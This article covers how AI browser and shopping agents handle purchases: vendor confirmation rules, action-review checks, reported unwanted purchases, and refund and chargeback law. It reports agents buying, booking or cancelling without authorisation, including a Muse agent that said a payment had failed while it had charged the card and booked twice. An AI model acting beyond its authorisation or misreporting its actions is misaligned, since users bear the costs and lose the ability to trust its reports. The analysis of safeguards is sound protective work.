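Anthropic's statements about purchases by Claude in Chrome conflict. The August version of the permissions guide prohibits purchases in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude*, the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, says that Claude will "still ask" before making a purchase, but the listing accompanies a version from 3 June and may have been out of date.

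The newest wording supports the listing, however. In late November, Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, said that purchases and financial actions "wait for you". The safety guide from the same month still left purchases off its list of prohibited actions. The current rule probably requires Claude to ask first, but Anthropic hasn't reconciled its pages. A user who wants no purchases at all shouldn't rely on the prohibition.

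Claude's automatic review in the browser also compares each action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. If it works as described, it should catch an agent that buys eggs when the user asked only for prices. An agent that buys the wrong shoes is harder to catch, because the user did ask for shoes.

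| Product | Rule on purchases | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Asks first, although one guide prohibits purchases | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's guide for developers | The agent must confirm immediately before the transaction | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approves each purchase with a face scan or similar check | November 2026 |
| Google's service for developers | Blocks the action or demands confirmation | October 2026 |
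| Gemini in Chrome | May ask the user to take over and finalise the payment | Undated |

Only the wallet's rule has a documented mechanism for withholding the means of payment. In Google's service, the developer's code has to enforce the verdict. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini, acting as a browser agent, might complete a purchase without the user's permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

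Some vendors treat banking and investments more strictly than shopping. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and similar high-risk tasks. According to OpenAI, it refused 94% of them in a test with artificial examples. Some other control would have to stop the remaining 6%, and a wrong transfer can cost far more than a mistaken grocery order.

### Purchases that nobody wanted

Public reports of unwanted purchases are still few, and some come from weak sources:

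| Agent | What it did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bought eggs when the user wanted a price comparison | $31.43 |
| Muse | Booked the same hotel stay twice | About $408, which the user avoided paying |
| Instinct | Left a user with a restaurant no-show fee | $200 |
| Not named | Agreed to a speaking slot at Davos | $30,000 |

The hotel case comes from The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details and the slightly lower amount come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary that no person reviewed before publication. According to the summary, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed, but the card had been charged and Muse had made two bookings. Hotel staff cancelled one.

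Meta says Muse asks for permission before making purchases, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. But a user who has approved one booking may see nothing wrong with a second attempt after an error message. A virtual card with a total spending limit slightly above the price of one stay would have declined the second charge, if the hotel took payment at booking.

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct, another personal agent, made reservations without authorisation and that one user faced a $200 fee. Booking a table usually costs nothing at the time, and the restaurant charges the card later if nobody comes, so a checker that looks for prices would treat the booking form as harmless.

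CBS News reported the Davos case. A card limit can't prevent an agent from agreeing to pay $30,000, because the agreement comes before any payment. To stop the agent from making such a promise by email, the user needs a gate on outgoing messages.

### Refunds and chargebacks

Returning the shoes compensates the buyer without reversing the purchase, and they still have to pack the parcel and perhaps pay for postage.

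In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This would cover the shoes but not eggs or a hotel room, because the law exempts goods that spoil quickly and accommodation booked for specific dates. Buyers can also lose this right once a download begins, if they have agreed to that. The United States has no general equivalent, so buyers there mostly depend on each shop's policy.

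Target's terms treat anything that an authorised shopping agent buys as a purchase the customer authorised, according to Thubron in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, but customers can still return the goods under the usual rules. For most household shopping, the right to return matters more than who authorised the order.

In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the money back from the shop after a dispute. US law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). These limits may not apply to an agent's mistakes. For debit cards and bank transfers, the law presumes that a customer who gave the agent their credentials authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond its instructions, according to Mondaq.

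Credit card customers have more grounds to dispute a purchase, for example if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. In practice, the shop then bears the loss. But if the order was for size 24 and the shop shipped size 24, it has a good defense against that complaint. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents.

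Evidence is another difficulty. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune that the company will ask, as in any other dispute, whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly. But a shop may recognise the company behind an agent without being able to identify the particular agent, according to a separate Fortune article (2026). AP2's signed mandates and receipts would help by recording what each party approved. These records would also help the shop if the user signed an order for the wrong size.

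An agent can also cause harm by cancelling a purchase, even if the user gets a refund. Instinct reportedly cancelled a user's flight while handling a query. If the airline returns the whole fare, the traveller still has to buy another seat at that day's price, if one is left.
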